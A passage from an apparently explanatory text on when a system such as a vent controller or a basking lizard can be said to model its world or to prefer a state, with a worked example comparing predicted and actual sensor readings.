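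The claim that the controller "models its world" always involves p\*, since calling it that means comparing a model with something outside the model. Testing the claim requires recording the weather as well as the readings, because a model can predict the readings perfectly and still lead to false beliefs about their causes. With the uneven sensor, and warm weather half the time, the closest consistent model gives a high reading a probability of 0.8 in warm weather and 0.2 in cold. Given the weather, the actual readings diverge from its predictions by an average of 0.03 nats per reading, which is small enough that one could fairly say the controller models its world approximately. Showing that a system also stores a separate prior would require an experiment like the lizard's change to winter.

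Saying that a system "prefers this state" requires a reward or a distribution of preferred outcomes, and none of q, p_m and p\* is either of these unless somebody stipulates that it is. Measuring how often the system is in the state gives only p\*, and treating that as a preference would imply that the basking lizard prefers cloud. To infer a preference, one has to observe the system's choices and know what it believes about the options, since the same choice can serve opposite goals under different beliefs. A lizard that can feel both a warm stone and a cold one has little doubt about either, so its choice between them is good evidence of what it prefers. This test doesn't work on the vent controller, because its only information about the weather comes from the sensor whose meaning is in dispute. To find out whether the vent should open in the warm or in the cold, one would have to ask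 whoever built it.
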